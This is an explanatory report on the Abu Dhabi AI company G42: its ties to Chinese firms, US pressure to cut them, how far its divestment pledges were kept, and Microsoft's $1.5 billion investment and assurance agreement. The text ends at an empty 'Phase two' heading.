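# G42's divestment from Chinese partners and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment

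## Who is G42, and why did its Chinese ties worry Washington?

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). It sells computing services, develops Arabic language models and has businesses in health care, genomics and mapping. In its early years it bought technology from China and the United States. In 2023, under American pressure, it pledged to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. American officials feared that chips and software sold to G42 would reach China. Their fear rested partly on ties that G42 had announced or that reporters could trace in company records, and partly on intelligence that the public knows only through unnamed officials.

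### The group and the people who run it

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the UAE's royal family and its national security adviser, founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a business news site. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) describes him as the company's chair and controlling shareholder. He was still chair in 2026, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats. The Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake have also invested. Because G42's chair is also the UAE's national security adviser, it is hard to separate the company's commercial decisions from the state's.

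G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. The Wire China also connects him and G42 with the creation of ToTok, a messaging app that, according to a New York Times investigation, the Emirati government used to spy on millions of phones. Xiao gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. He confirmed this to Fortune in November 2023 and said he had been "answering a call to action from this nation" since moving to the UAE almost nine years earlier.

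The two G42 companies that matter most for chips and models are Core42 and Inception. G42 formed Core42 in October 2023 by merging Inception, its model developer, with G42 Cloud and an IT services firm called Injazat. Inception's chief executive, Andrew Jackson, became Core42's chief AI officer. In 2024 G42 relaunched Inception as a separate company, again under Jackson, and put it in charge of the Jais Arabic models, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models*. Core42 kept the computing side and describes itself as a specialist in AI infrastructure and "sovereign cloud", meaning computing services that stay under one country's control (Core42, 2025). Inception has since been renamed Inception42 (Campaign Middle East, 2026).

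### Why a buyer of Nvidia chips is exposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, has two main ways of stopping American technology from reaching a foreign company. It can restrict the product by requiring an export licence, which is permission to send an item to a named recipient. Sellers need one to ship advanced AI chips to certain destinations, and BIS can refuse it, delay it or attach conditions. In August 2023 the US extended its chip restrictions to some Middle Eastern countries, fearing that China would obtain the chips through third countries or use them there, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. BIS can also restrict the customer by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot get US products, services or technology without government approval.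 After Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics maker, was listed, it had to stop working with US companies and eventually lost Google's Android system for its phones, as Cabral (2024) notes in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*.

Nvidia could not ship G42 advanced chips unless BIS agreed, and a listing would also have made G42's dealings with Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI depend on government approval. Washington did not need authority over G42 because it had authority over the American sellers. It has since used that authority to bargain. Before approving chip sales to the UAE, the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the Emiratis to honour their investment pledges, and it then imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

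### The ties on record

G42's use of Huawei equipment is undisputed. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei supplied servers and other data-centre hardware. In November 2023 Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, spoke of leaving behind a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", and added that G42's operations complied fully with regulations. The relationship is older than G42. In 2017 Pegasus, Xiao's previous company, signed an agreement with Huawei to develop technology for smart cities and public safety.

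G42 began working with BGI, a Chinese genetics group, during the pandemic, and in 2020 announced a joint Covid detection laboratory with BGI Genomics. It also ran a vaccine trial with the Chinese drug maker Sinopharm, and the two formed a joint venture to manufacture the vaccine for the Middle East. BIS first put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, in July 2020, a few months after G42 announced the laboratory, so the laboratory did not violate the list at the outset. BIS added more BGI subsidiaries in March 2023, saying their genetic data might help the Chinese government monitor people. It is unclear from the record how much of the BGI partnership was still active by late 2023, when it became a political issue in Washington.

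G42 also held shares in Chinese companies, chiefly through the 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund it set up. In early 2023 the fund bought more than $100 million of stock in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* relays that figure from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed sources. The Wire China also found the stake in PitchBook, a commercial database of investments. At ByteDance's valuation of $220 billion, $100 million buys about 0.05% of the company, and the money did not go to ByteDance because the fund bought from existing investors. A holding of that size gives China no chips and little cash, and it looks more like a sign of where G42 expected to do business than a security problem in itself.

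The Wire China searched corporate records and found less familiar links. G42 had opened two subsidiaries in China, G42 Shanghai Investment and Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. He had earlier been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI firm that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil and oppress China's Uyghur minority. G42 had also invested in HeyGears, a Guangzhou 3D-printing company where Xiao was vice-chairman. G42 answered the site's questions with a general statement about "responsible AI solutions" and partners "with shared values".

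These records show that G42 had Chinese suppliers, partners, staff and investments, but not that American technology went to China through any of them.

### What officials told the New York Times

On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies and senior officials thought advanced American technology might reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. According to The Decoder's account of the article, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon when the sheikh visited. The CIA's director, William Burns, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, helped lead further talks in Washington and Abu Dhabi. They urged G42 to cut its Chinese ties, and the possibility of sanctions came up.

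Two officials familiar with the intelligence reports told the newspaper of a second worry, that G42's dealings with Chinese companies could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. The CIA had also written a classified profile of Xiao. The article did not report the profile's conclusions, so its existence shows only that the agency was interested in him.

The report is good evidence that the Biden administration was worried at a high level, since so many named officials took part in the talks. It is much weaker evidence that anything had leaked. The officials described what G42 might make possible, and The Decoder's fairly full summary mentions no specific chip, model or data set that had leaked.

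Xiao replied on stage in Abu Dhabi two days later. He said he had not finished reading the article, and that G42 made sure there was "no leakage of sensitive information" through its data-centre link with the United States. But he conceded that the difficulty comes when data or models reach a client's hands, "where you don't have that type of control anymore". American officials had much the same concern about G42, which was itself a client of American companies.

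### The Select Committee's letter

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He alleged that Xiao ran or was affiliated with "an expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed technology with military uses and supported human rights abuses. He also wrote that G42 maintained "active relationships" with Huawei and BGI.

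Gallagher described several risks. Hardware and software from Microsoft, Dell and other American firms might reach G42's Chinese affiliates. BGI might use G42's computing capacity to analyse genetic data it had collected from Americans. Huawei might get advanced computing through G42's cloud. Cloud access is the hardest of these to police, because a Chinese customer could use restricted chips remotely while the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi.

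In the letter, Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. He wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any that the department thought did not. Five of the 13 were DarkMatter companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. The 13 also included Inception, listed as Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, but not Core42, which ran G42's cloud and had absorbed Inception less than three months before.

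Much of this rests on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the letter does not reproduce. Its footnotes mostly cite press reports, including the November New York Times article, so the letter is only partly independent of what the newspaper had already published. The letter says that a former laboratory director at the University of California, Los Angeles, did defence-funded research while he belonged to a Chinese state talent programme, and that he had joint projects with Inception. The summary on the committee's website, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), goes further and says that he "stole" the research, a word the letter does not use.

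G42 responded to both the newspaper and the committee in its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* dates to 11 January. The company "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It said that its worldwide partnerships included "some Chinese companies", as was normal for a global technology business, but that its strategy since 2022 had been "not to engage with Chinese companies" in advanced technologies.

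The 42XFund bought its ByteDance shares in 2023, after the strategy had supposedly begun. G42 could reply that a financial stake is not engagement in advanced technology, and perhaps the statement was meant that way, but an American official reading it had reason to ask whether the purchase was consistent with the strategy.

### The missile intelligence

The most serious allegation became public after Gallagher wrote. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that in 2022 US intelligence agencies had obtained information that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

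The newspaper spoke to six people familiar with the intelligence, but each detail came from fewer of them. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two sources said the technology went to Huawei, two said it had improved the missiles, and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It is unclear whether these were the same two people each time. All the sources were unnamed, and nobody outside government can inspect the intelligence they described. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the think tank FDD, uses the story to argue for tighter controls on the UAE but still calls G42's part in the transfer unconfirmed.

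Even if the intelligence is right, it does not establish what G42 intended. The Financial Times said it was unclear whether the company knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and US officials disagreed about this. Flight software can have civilian uses, and G42 had expanded into aeronautics and satellites. The UAE may not have broken any law either. That depends largely on whose technology it was, since American export controls follow American technology abroad but do not generally cover what an Emirati company develops itself. The Senate Banking Democrats' report says that G42 provided "U.S. technology" and cites the Financial Times. But press accounts of that article describe the technology as G42's or the UAE's, so the Democrats' wording should carry little weight without further evidence.

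G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025).

Whether or not the intelligence was true, it helps explain why Washington pushed so hard in 2023. The Biden administration already had doubts about the UAE when it received the intelligence. In 2021 it had pressed the Emiratis to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected of having a military purpose. "Intel was flashing red," one former official told the Financial Times, and G42 and the UAE seemed to be "drifting into China's orbit". Officials argued over whether to work more closely with the UAE if it agreed to stop working with China. The White House eventually sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the United States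 and China for its AI industry. Raimondo reportedly told senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out".

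## What did G42 promise to give up, and did it?

G42 made its pledges in three steps: a private understanding with the US government in 2023, a public promise about hardware that December, and a statement in February 2024 that its fund had sold its Chinese investments. The evidence that G42 removed its Chinese hardware is fairly good, although most of it comes from G42 and Microsoft. The evidence that the fund sold its Chinese investments is much weaker. A Hong Kong listing document suggests that one $100 million stake was still in the original buyer's name seven months after the fund said it had sold everything.

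### The pledges

In the summer of 2023, BIS officials told a visiting Emirati representative to choose a side or risk sanctions on G42, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper summarising Bloomberg's reporting. G42 reached an understanding with BIS that year. It would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that G42 would in return get assured access to American AI technology such as Nvidia chips.

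Bloomberg revealed the understanding on 16 April 2024, the day after Microsoft announced its investment. Neither side appears to have published a text. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that it was still unclear what exactly G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. Congress seems to have known no more. A Republican staffer on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said staff delegations were visiting the UAE partly to insist that the Emiratis honour whatever commitments they had made, according to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished.

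G42 describes the change as its own choice. It told Bloomberg that it wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which were American, and a senior representative later said it had sold its Chinese stakes "willingly". That may be true, but according to Bloomberg's sources, G42 would have faced punishment if it had not made the change.

G42 made its second pledge in December 2023, when its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." He said G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, and he gave a commercial reason for dropping Chinese AI partners: "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain." As Confino describes it, the pledge was about buying hardware. A company can stop buying servers and keep running its old ones for years, so it matters whether G42 also removed the hardware it already had.

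G42's 42XFund presented the third pledge as already fulfilled, telling the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had "divested from all its investments in China". It would not discuss individual deals or say how much it had held there. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the sale included the ByteDance shares, worth an estimated $100 million (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, reposted by Bumfrey, 2024).

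Xiao repeated the claim on the record on 12 February. "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested," he said in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024), and G42 therefore had "no need anymore for any physical China presence". He did not quite say that G42 had closed its offices there. Export Compliance Daily reported that Mike Gallagher, the congressman who a month earlier had asked for G42 to be put on the Entity List, said he was glad to see it "reduce its investment exposure".

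### The hardware

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest account of what happened to the equipment. Its four authors visited the UAE in October 2024 and interviewed officials and executives. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the text.

A G42 representative said the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. A representative also admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value, so the cost to G42 was probably well below that figure. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42 facilities and watched Huawei equipment being removed and discarded.

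Microsoft's account is the closest the public record has to an outside check. Microsoft had a stake in the outcome, since it had put $1.5 billion into G42 and wanted export licences for the UAE. But inventing the account would have been risky, because American officials could have asked to see the same rooms. A bigger limitation is that CSIS does not report how many sites Microsoft's staff saw, or when. CSIS's own researchers toured one 21-megawatt data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft, where old Huawei servers were unlikely to be found.

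The date of the removal is also uncertain. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and that its UAE data centres were built only with Western hardware. But in June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, was still talking about a transition. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was "generally a positive development".

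Chhabra said that it would take time to move away from "an untrusted vendor", which suggests that the work was unfinished, although headlines claimed that the deal had already got rid of Huawei. Reports differ on whether he described G42's work with Huawei as current or past. TechCentral quotes him describing the UAE as a place "where you have G42 working very closely with Huawei", while Fast Company Middle East's *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties* has "had" instead of "have". Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) likewise reports, though only in passing, that G42 was building data centres with Huawei equipment until about mid-2024. G42 probably removed most of the equipment between the December pledge and the CSIS visit the following October.

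By July 2024, G42 had hired a third-party auditor to check whether it was keeping its terms on Chinese equipment, several people told Bloomberg. Some US officials worried that the large fee amounted to a conflict of interest. Companies normally pay their own auditors, so the fee alone does not discredit the work. But outsiders cannot judge the audit because Bloomberg did not name the auditor, and neither G42 nor the US government appears to have published the findings.

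Chhabra said that Washington's enforcement of such agreements would "vary by context". It might mean diplomatic talks, or pressure from an American vendor that wanted its own assurances. In G42's case that vendor was Microsoft, which would also lose business if the arrangement collapsed.

In February 2026, G42 announced a system for controlling the American chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The system may help show where Nvidia's chips are, but it is not evidence of what happened to Huawei's servers.

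The US government's conduct is more informative. It allowed Nvidia chips into G42's data centres, and the removal of Chinese hardware helped persuade officials, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of what Semafor's sources said. Those officials could ask for more evidence than the public has seen, and they were apparently satisfied enough to allow the chips.

CSIS remained sceptical, partly because China had not complained. China has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, and CSIS thought China's silence might be a sign of a quiet understanding with the UAE. This seems a weak reason for doubt, because G42 had already bought the equipment, some of it was old, and China had a large trading relationship with the UAE to protect.

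Their point about other Emirati companies is better. The state-owned telecoms group e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 covering energy efficiency in its data centres. At the time, e& owned 40% of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the other 60%. G42's pledge did not bind e&. One senior Emirati official told the authors that decoupling from China was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology shared with the United States. Huawei remained in the country's networks even if G42 removed all its Huawei servers.

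### The holdings

On 8 July 2024, five months after the 42XFund said it had left China, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager, had taken over the fund's management. People familiar with the matter said the fund had stakes in units of Chinese companies including ByteDance and JD.com, an online retailer. Lunate planned to hire a small team to help manage them. Until then, a G42 subsidiary had managed the Shanghai-based fund, according to EnterpriseAM.

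Sheikh Tahnoon is at the top of both Lunate and G42. Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, which he chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding and is also G42's parent company.

If the 42XFund sold its ByteDance shares to an outsider, the fund received cash and Sheikh Tahnoon's companies had no further interest in the shares. If Lunate merely replaced G42 as manager, the fund still owned the shares and its investors still profited from them, but different people decided whether to hold or sell. G42 could also have passed its own interest in the fund to another company in the group. It could then truthfully say that it had no Chinese investments, even though the sheikh's companies together held as many Chinese investments as before. The fund also had other financial backers, Gulf Business reported in 2023, so G42's share of it is unclear.

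Xiao's statement that "our" investments were "already divested" would be true if G42 had passed its interest to a sister company. The fund's statement is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report, because the fund was describing its own investments. Either the fund had not sold everything in February, or Bloomberg's sources were describing stakes the fund no longer held.

Evidence on the JD.com stake comes from Jingdong Industrials, the JD.com unit that sells industrial supplies, which applied to list in Hong Kong on 30 September 2024. Its application names the 42XFund among five investors in a $300 million share sale in March 2023. It also lists the legal entities that bought the shares. One of them, Expansion Project Technologies Holding SPV RSC Ltd, is almost certainly the 42XFund's, because the others match the remaining four investors better and "RSC" is a type of company registered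 in Abu Dhabi. This entity paid $100 million for 38,644,356 shares. It still held all of them, 1.57% of the company, at the date of the application.

So the entity that bought the shares still held them seven months after the fund announced a complete exit. This supports Bloomberg's report, and the evidence comes from a company with no obvious reason to take sides over G42. It does not prove that the fund's statement was false. Expansion Project Technologies is a holding vehicle, a company that exists to own an investment. Jingdong Industrials' list of shareholders names the vehicle but not its owners, so the whole vehicle could have been sold to Lunate or someone else without changing the list. Jingdong Industrials' shares began trading in December 2025, according to Caixin Global's *JD.com's Industrial Unit Slides in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (2025), and this gave early investors a public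 market in which to sell.

What happened to the ByteDance stake is less clear, because ByteDance is private and does not publish a list of its shareholders. The Financial Times's two sources said the fund had sold the shares. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the fund sold them in November 2023, along with its stakes in xFusion, a server maker, and Honor, a phone maker, both former Huawei businesses. The representative did not mention JD.com's unit. But in July 2024, Bloomberg's sources said the fund still held a stake in ByteDance. None of these sources is named, and the fund never identified a buyer or a price.

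A G42 spokesman referred Bloomberg's questions to the 42XFund, whose representatives did not respond. Lunate and Microsoft declined to comment, and the UAE government did not reply. Their silence doesn't prove anything, but if the fund had sold to an outsider, it could easily have said so.

### How far the doubts go

Some American officials had doubts before the Lunate report appeared. Earlier that July, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate entirely from China. The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and G42 declined to comment. On 10 July two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, wrote to the White House about the Microsoft partnership. They asked for a classified briefing because they feared that American technology could still reach the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar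 Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024).

Later critics went further on little new evidence. CSIS judged that the transfer to Lunate looked more like "a reorganization than true divestment". It also noted that Lunate offered an index fund with large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi, but the fund shows little about what happened to G42's shares. In 2026 the Senate Banking Democrats wrote that reporting suggested G42 had tried to "obfuscate its ties to Beijing" by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Their footnote cites only Bloomberg's Lunate article, which CSIS had also relied on. The Democrats were making a case against the Trump administration, and "obfuscate" implies an intention to conceal that Bloomberg did not report. The Jingdong Industrials application is better evidence of a problem with the divestment, though it does not show anyone's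 motive either.

Whether the transfer broke a promise depends on what BIS asked for. If BIS wanted the company receiving American chips to have no business in China, handing the fund to Lunate mostly achieved that. But the transfer did almost nothing to end Sheikh Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology, if that was the aim, because he oversees both firms.

| Pledge | Evidence that G42 kept it | What remains unconfirmed |
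|---|---|---|
| Pare back in China (understanding with BIS, 2023) | Removal of Chinese hardware; Xiao's statement that G42 had divested and needed no presence in China | The exact terms; whether G42 closed its Chinese offices; whether a transfer to a sister company was allowed |
| Phase out Huawei hardware (December 2023) | G42's account of scrapping $1.7–2 billion of Chinese equipment; Microsoft's account that its staff saw Huawei equipment removed | Whether G42 cleared every site, and when; what the auditor found |
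| Sell the ByteDance shares (reported as done, February 2024) | Two unnamed sources and a G42 representative | The buyer and price; whether the stake passed to Lunate's management instead |
| Sell all other Chinese investments (stated as done, February 2024) | General statements by the 42XFund and Xiao; a G42 representative's account of selling xFusion and Honor | Who owned the vehicle that still held the JD.com unit's shares in September 2024, and whether it has sold them since |

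## What did Microsoft get, and what does the assurance agreement require?

For its $1.5 billion, Microsoft got a minority stake in G42, a seat on the board, a large Azure cloud customer and a partner for expanding abroad. G42 also signed a contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, that limits what it may do with Microsoft's technology and lets Microsoft check that it complies. The US government was counting on the contract to help keep American technology away from China. Neither company has published the text, and most of what is known comes from Microsoft or from reporters who interviewed Microsoft executives and American officials.

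### The money and the cloud

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would buy the stake in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Neither company has said what percentage Microsoft bought, so outsiders cannot work out the deal's valuation of G42. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, and the two companies planned to expand together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. In their joint press release (G42, 2024), they promised only to "support the establishment" of a $1 billion fund for developers, which leaves open who would pay for it.

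Besides the cash, G42 could use AI computing power in Microsoft's UAE data centre and sell Microsoft services that run on advanced chips, according to *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald.

Much of the $1.5 billion goes back to Microsoft as G42 pays its Azure bills, as Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* pointed out. Axios gave no figure, and the companies have not disclosed how much G42 agreed to spend. If G42 spent a hypothetical $300 million a year, it would have paid Microsoft $1.5 billion after five years, and Microsoft would still own its shares. Microsoft's profit would be much smaller, because it has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that G42 uses. Still, the investment gave Microsoft a customer as well as a stake, and competition authorities in the United States,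 the European Union and Britain were already looking into deals of this kind.

G42 has a lot of data it could put on Azure. Its health company, M42, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project by late 2024, and Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data inside the country. G42 executives told CSIS that M42 would be a strong and growing customer for Microsoft's new data centres. Some of the fees come from G42's clients. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, agreed to move its data centre to Azure and use Core42's software on top of it.

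The executives also told CSIS that G42 had been looking for a partnership with Microsoft, not capital. Microsoft wanted to establish itself in the Gulf before Chinese companies could. Its officials said that, with enough chips, they could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because moving to another cloud is expensive. CSIS was sceptical, with good reason. G42 has skilled engineers and buys from several chip makers, and Core42 designs its services so that customers don't have to care whose chips the services run on.

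### Kenya

The first joint project abroad was a data centre in Kenya. G42 and a Kenyan firm, EcoCloud, announced it in March 2024 as a geothermal-powered site that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1 gigawatt. Microsoft's executives told CSIS that this plan helped persuade them to invest in G42. Microsoft joined the project in May and, with G42, promised an initial $1 billion for Kenya, including a data centre to run Azure.

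The developers had not broken ground on the Kenyan data centre by September 2025, and in May 2026, the month it was due to open, Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to go ahead. Kenya's president, William Ruto, blamed a lack of electricity. He said the centre would need a third of the country's roughly 3,000 megawatts of capacity, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country". Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave a different reason, citing people familiar with the talks. They said Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to pay for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted.

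The dispute over payments is probably the better explanation. Ruto's figure fits the full gigawatt, but the first 100 megawatts would have taken only about 3% of Kenya's capacity. He was also using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme. Semafor's sources said the Kenyan Treasury had never approved funding for the project, which suggests money was a problem from early on.

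Nobody has formally cancelled the Kenya data centre, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies* (Lusige, 2026) reported that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, denied that the government had suspended it. But in September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

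### Brad Smith's seat

The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists seven people at the board's last meeting of 2025: Smith; the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon; G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao; its lawyer, Martin Edelman; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the telecoms group e&; and Egon Durban of the investment firm Silver Lake. If those seven are the whole board, Smith has one of seven votes.

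A director normally sees a company's accounts and plans, questions its managers and votes on major decisions. Smith should therefore hear early if G42 proposes a new Chinese partner, and US officials would notice if he resigned in protest. But on his own he cannot block a decision or dismiss Xiao, and a board seat does not by itself let him send inspectors into G42's data centers. Minority investors sometimes negotiate a veto over particular decisions, but neither Microsoft nor G42 has disclosed one.

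Directors generally owe loyalty and confidentiality to their company, so Smith cannot simply pass G42's board papers to American officials. He would also normally have to recuse himself from board votes on contracts with Microsoft, which are a large part of what the two companies do together.

Little is public about what Smith has done on G42's board. He took part when the board planned its strategy for 2025, according to The Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft's Smith at the table*, but published accounts of these meetings do not record who argued for what. He probably still holds the seat, since he was president of Microsoft in October 2026, when Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) appeared, and there is no public sign that he has left the board.

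### A contract between two companies

The assurance agreement gives Microsoft more power over G42 than the board seat does. It is a contract between the two companies, although its name includes the word "intergovernmental". In November 2025 Microsoft called it a "binding framework between two private companies", developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government. In 2024 no agreement between the two governments covered the transfer of sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a Reuters article based partly on an interview with Smith. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said only that American officials had been "extensively briefed" and were "comfortable" with the contract.

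Microsoft's assurances are stronger than G42's. The US government can fine Microsoft and refuse it export licences, while G42 answers to the UAE government, whose national security adviser is also G42's chairman.

Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on several subjects:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
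- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, meaning checks on who is really buying a service

Microsoft did not say which standards it meant, but documents that G42 showed CSIS give some idea of what G42 does in practice. G42 had adopted more than 100 controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It also kept the records that US export licences require and looked more closely at customers who train the most advanced models. A G42 executive said some of these measures went beyond what Microsoft and the US government required. CSIS also cites a Semafor report that US defence contractors audit the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit.

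The executive complained that compliance had made G42's costs "too high" and was driving customers to less strict competitors. If that is true, the controls are being applied in practice. The CSIS researchers could not verify them fully, but what they saw on their tour looked like normal commercial practice. They doubted that this would be enough against a state's hackers. Microsoft's own record somewhat supports that doubt. In March 2024, a month before the deal, a US review board sharply criticised the company over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained senior American officials' data.

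"Responsible AI" is the vaguest subject on the list. In February 2025, Microsoft, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation to promote good practice in the Middle East and the developing world. It does research and drafts ethical frameworks. Microsoft's description mentions no power to supervise G42, and the foundation would be poorly placed to do so because G42 is one of its founders.

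Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 cannot let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. According to Deccan Herald, G42 cannot use the technology for surveillance and must get permission before sharing it with other governments or militaries. Microsoft can audit how G42 uses the technology.

Much of what the agreement requires depends on definitions that outsiders have not seen. A Chinese firm that only ran a finished model, without training one, might not break the training rule as Microsoft's executives described it. "Other governments" presumably excludes the UAE's own, one of G42's main customers. It is also unclear whether "surveillance" includes, for example, police searching camera footage with a general-purpose AI model.

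If G42 breaks the rules, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, where private arbitrators decide the case instead of an Emirati court. Microsoft told Reuters that it could then seize G42's assets in many countries. This is plausible because most countries, including the UAE, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The size of the penalties is not public. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so Microsoft could win a case against G42 without the public learning of the breach.

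### How a breach might play out

Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a subsidiary in Dubai under an unremarkable name. The subsidiary rents computing power on Azure through Core42, G42's cloud company, and uses it to train a model.

Core42 has the first chance to catch this, when it checks who owns its new customer. It could be deceived if the owner hides behind a local partner, or it could want the sale and not look very hard. Microsoft has another chance because it runs the underlying cloud and could notice a big training job, which keeps many chips busy for days or weeks. It probably could not read much of the customer's data, because Core42's software encrypts what customers store and process, partly to keep foreign governments from reading Emirati data. The same encryption could make an auditor's work harder. American intelligence agencies might also recognise the subsidiary's owner,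 but they would then have to decide whether to tell Microsoft.

Once Microsoft knew of a breach, it could presumably cut the customer off, then audit G42, demand a penalty and go to arbitration. That would mean punishing a company that it partly owns and that pays it for cloud services, and admitting that its own supervision had failed. But Microsoft needs export licences and sells a great deal to the US government, and officials who caught it hiding a breach would have little reason to trust it again. In a serious case, that risk would probably outweigh the embarrassment. It is less clear what Microsoft would do about a small or ambiguous breach.

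The US government could not take G42 to arbitration unless the unpublished text gives it that right, so it would have to use export law. If the sale broke a condition of the licence under which Microsoft had imported the chips, BIS could penalise whoever was responsible and revoke the licence. Otherwise, the government would have fewer legal options. By May 2024 American regulators had proposed but not enacted a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers, so the contract filled a gap in the law. BIS could still refuse future licences for G42 or put it on the Entity List, which is a strong threat as long as G42 wants more American chips. But neither BIS nor a London arbitrator could get the trained model back from China.

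### Phase two

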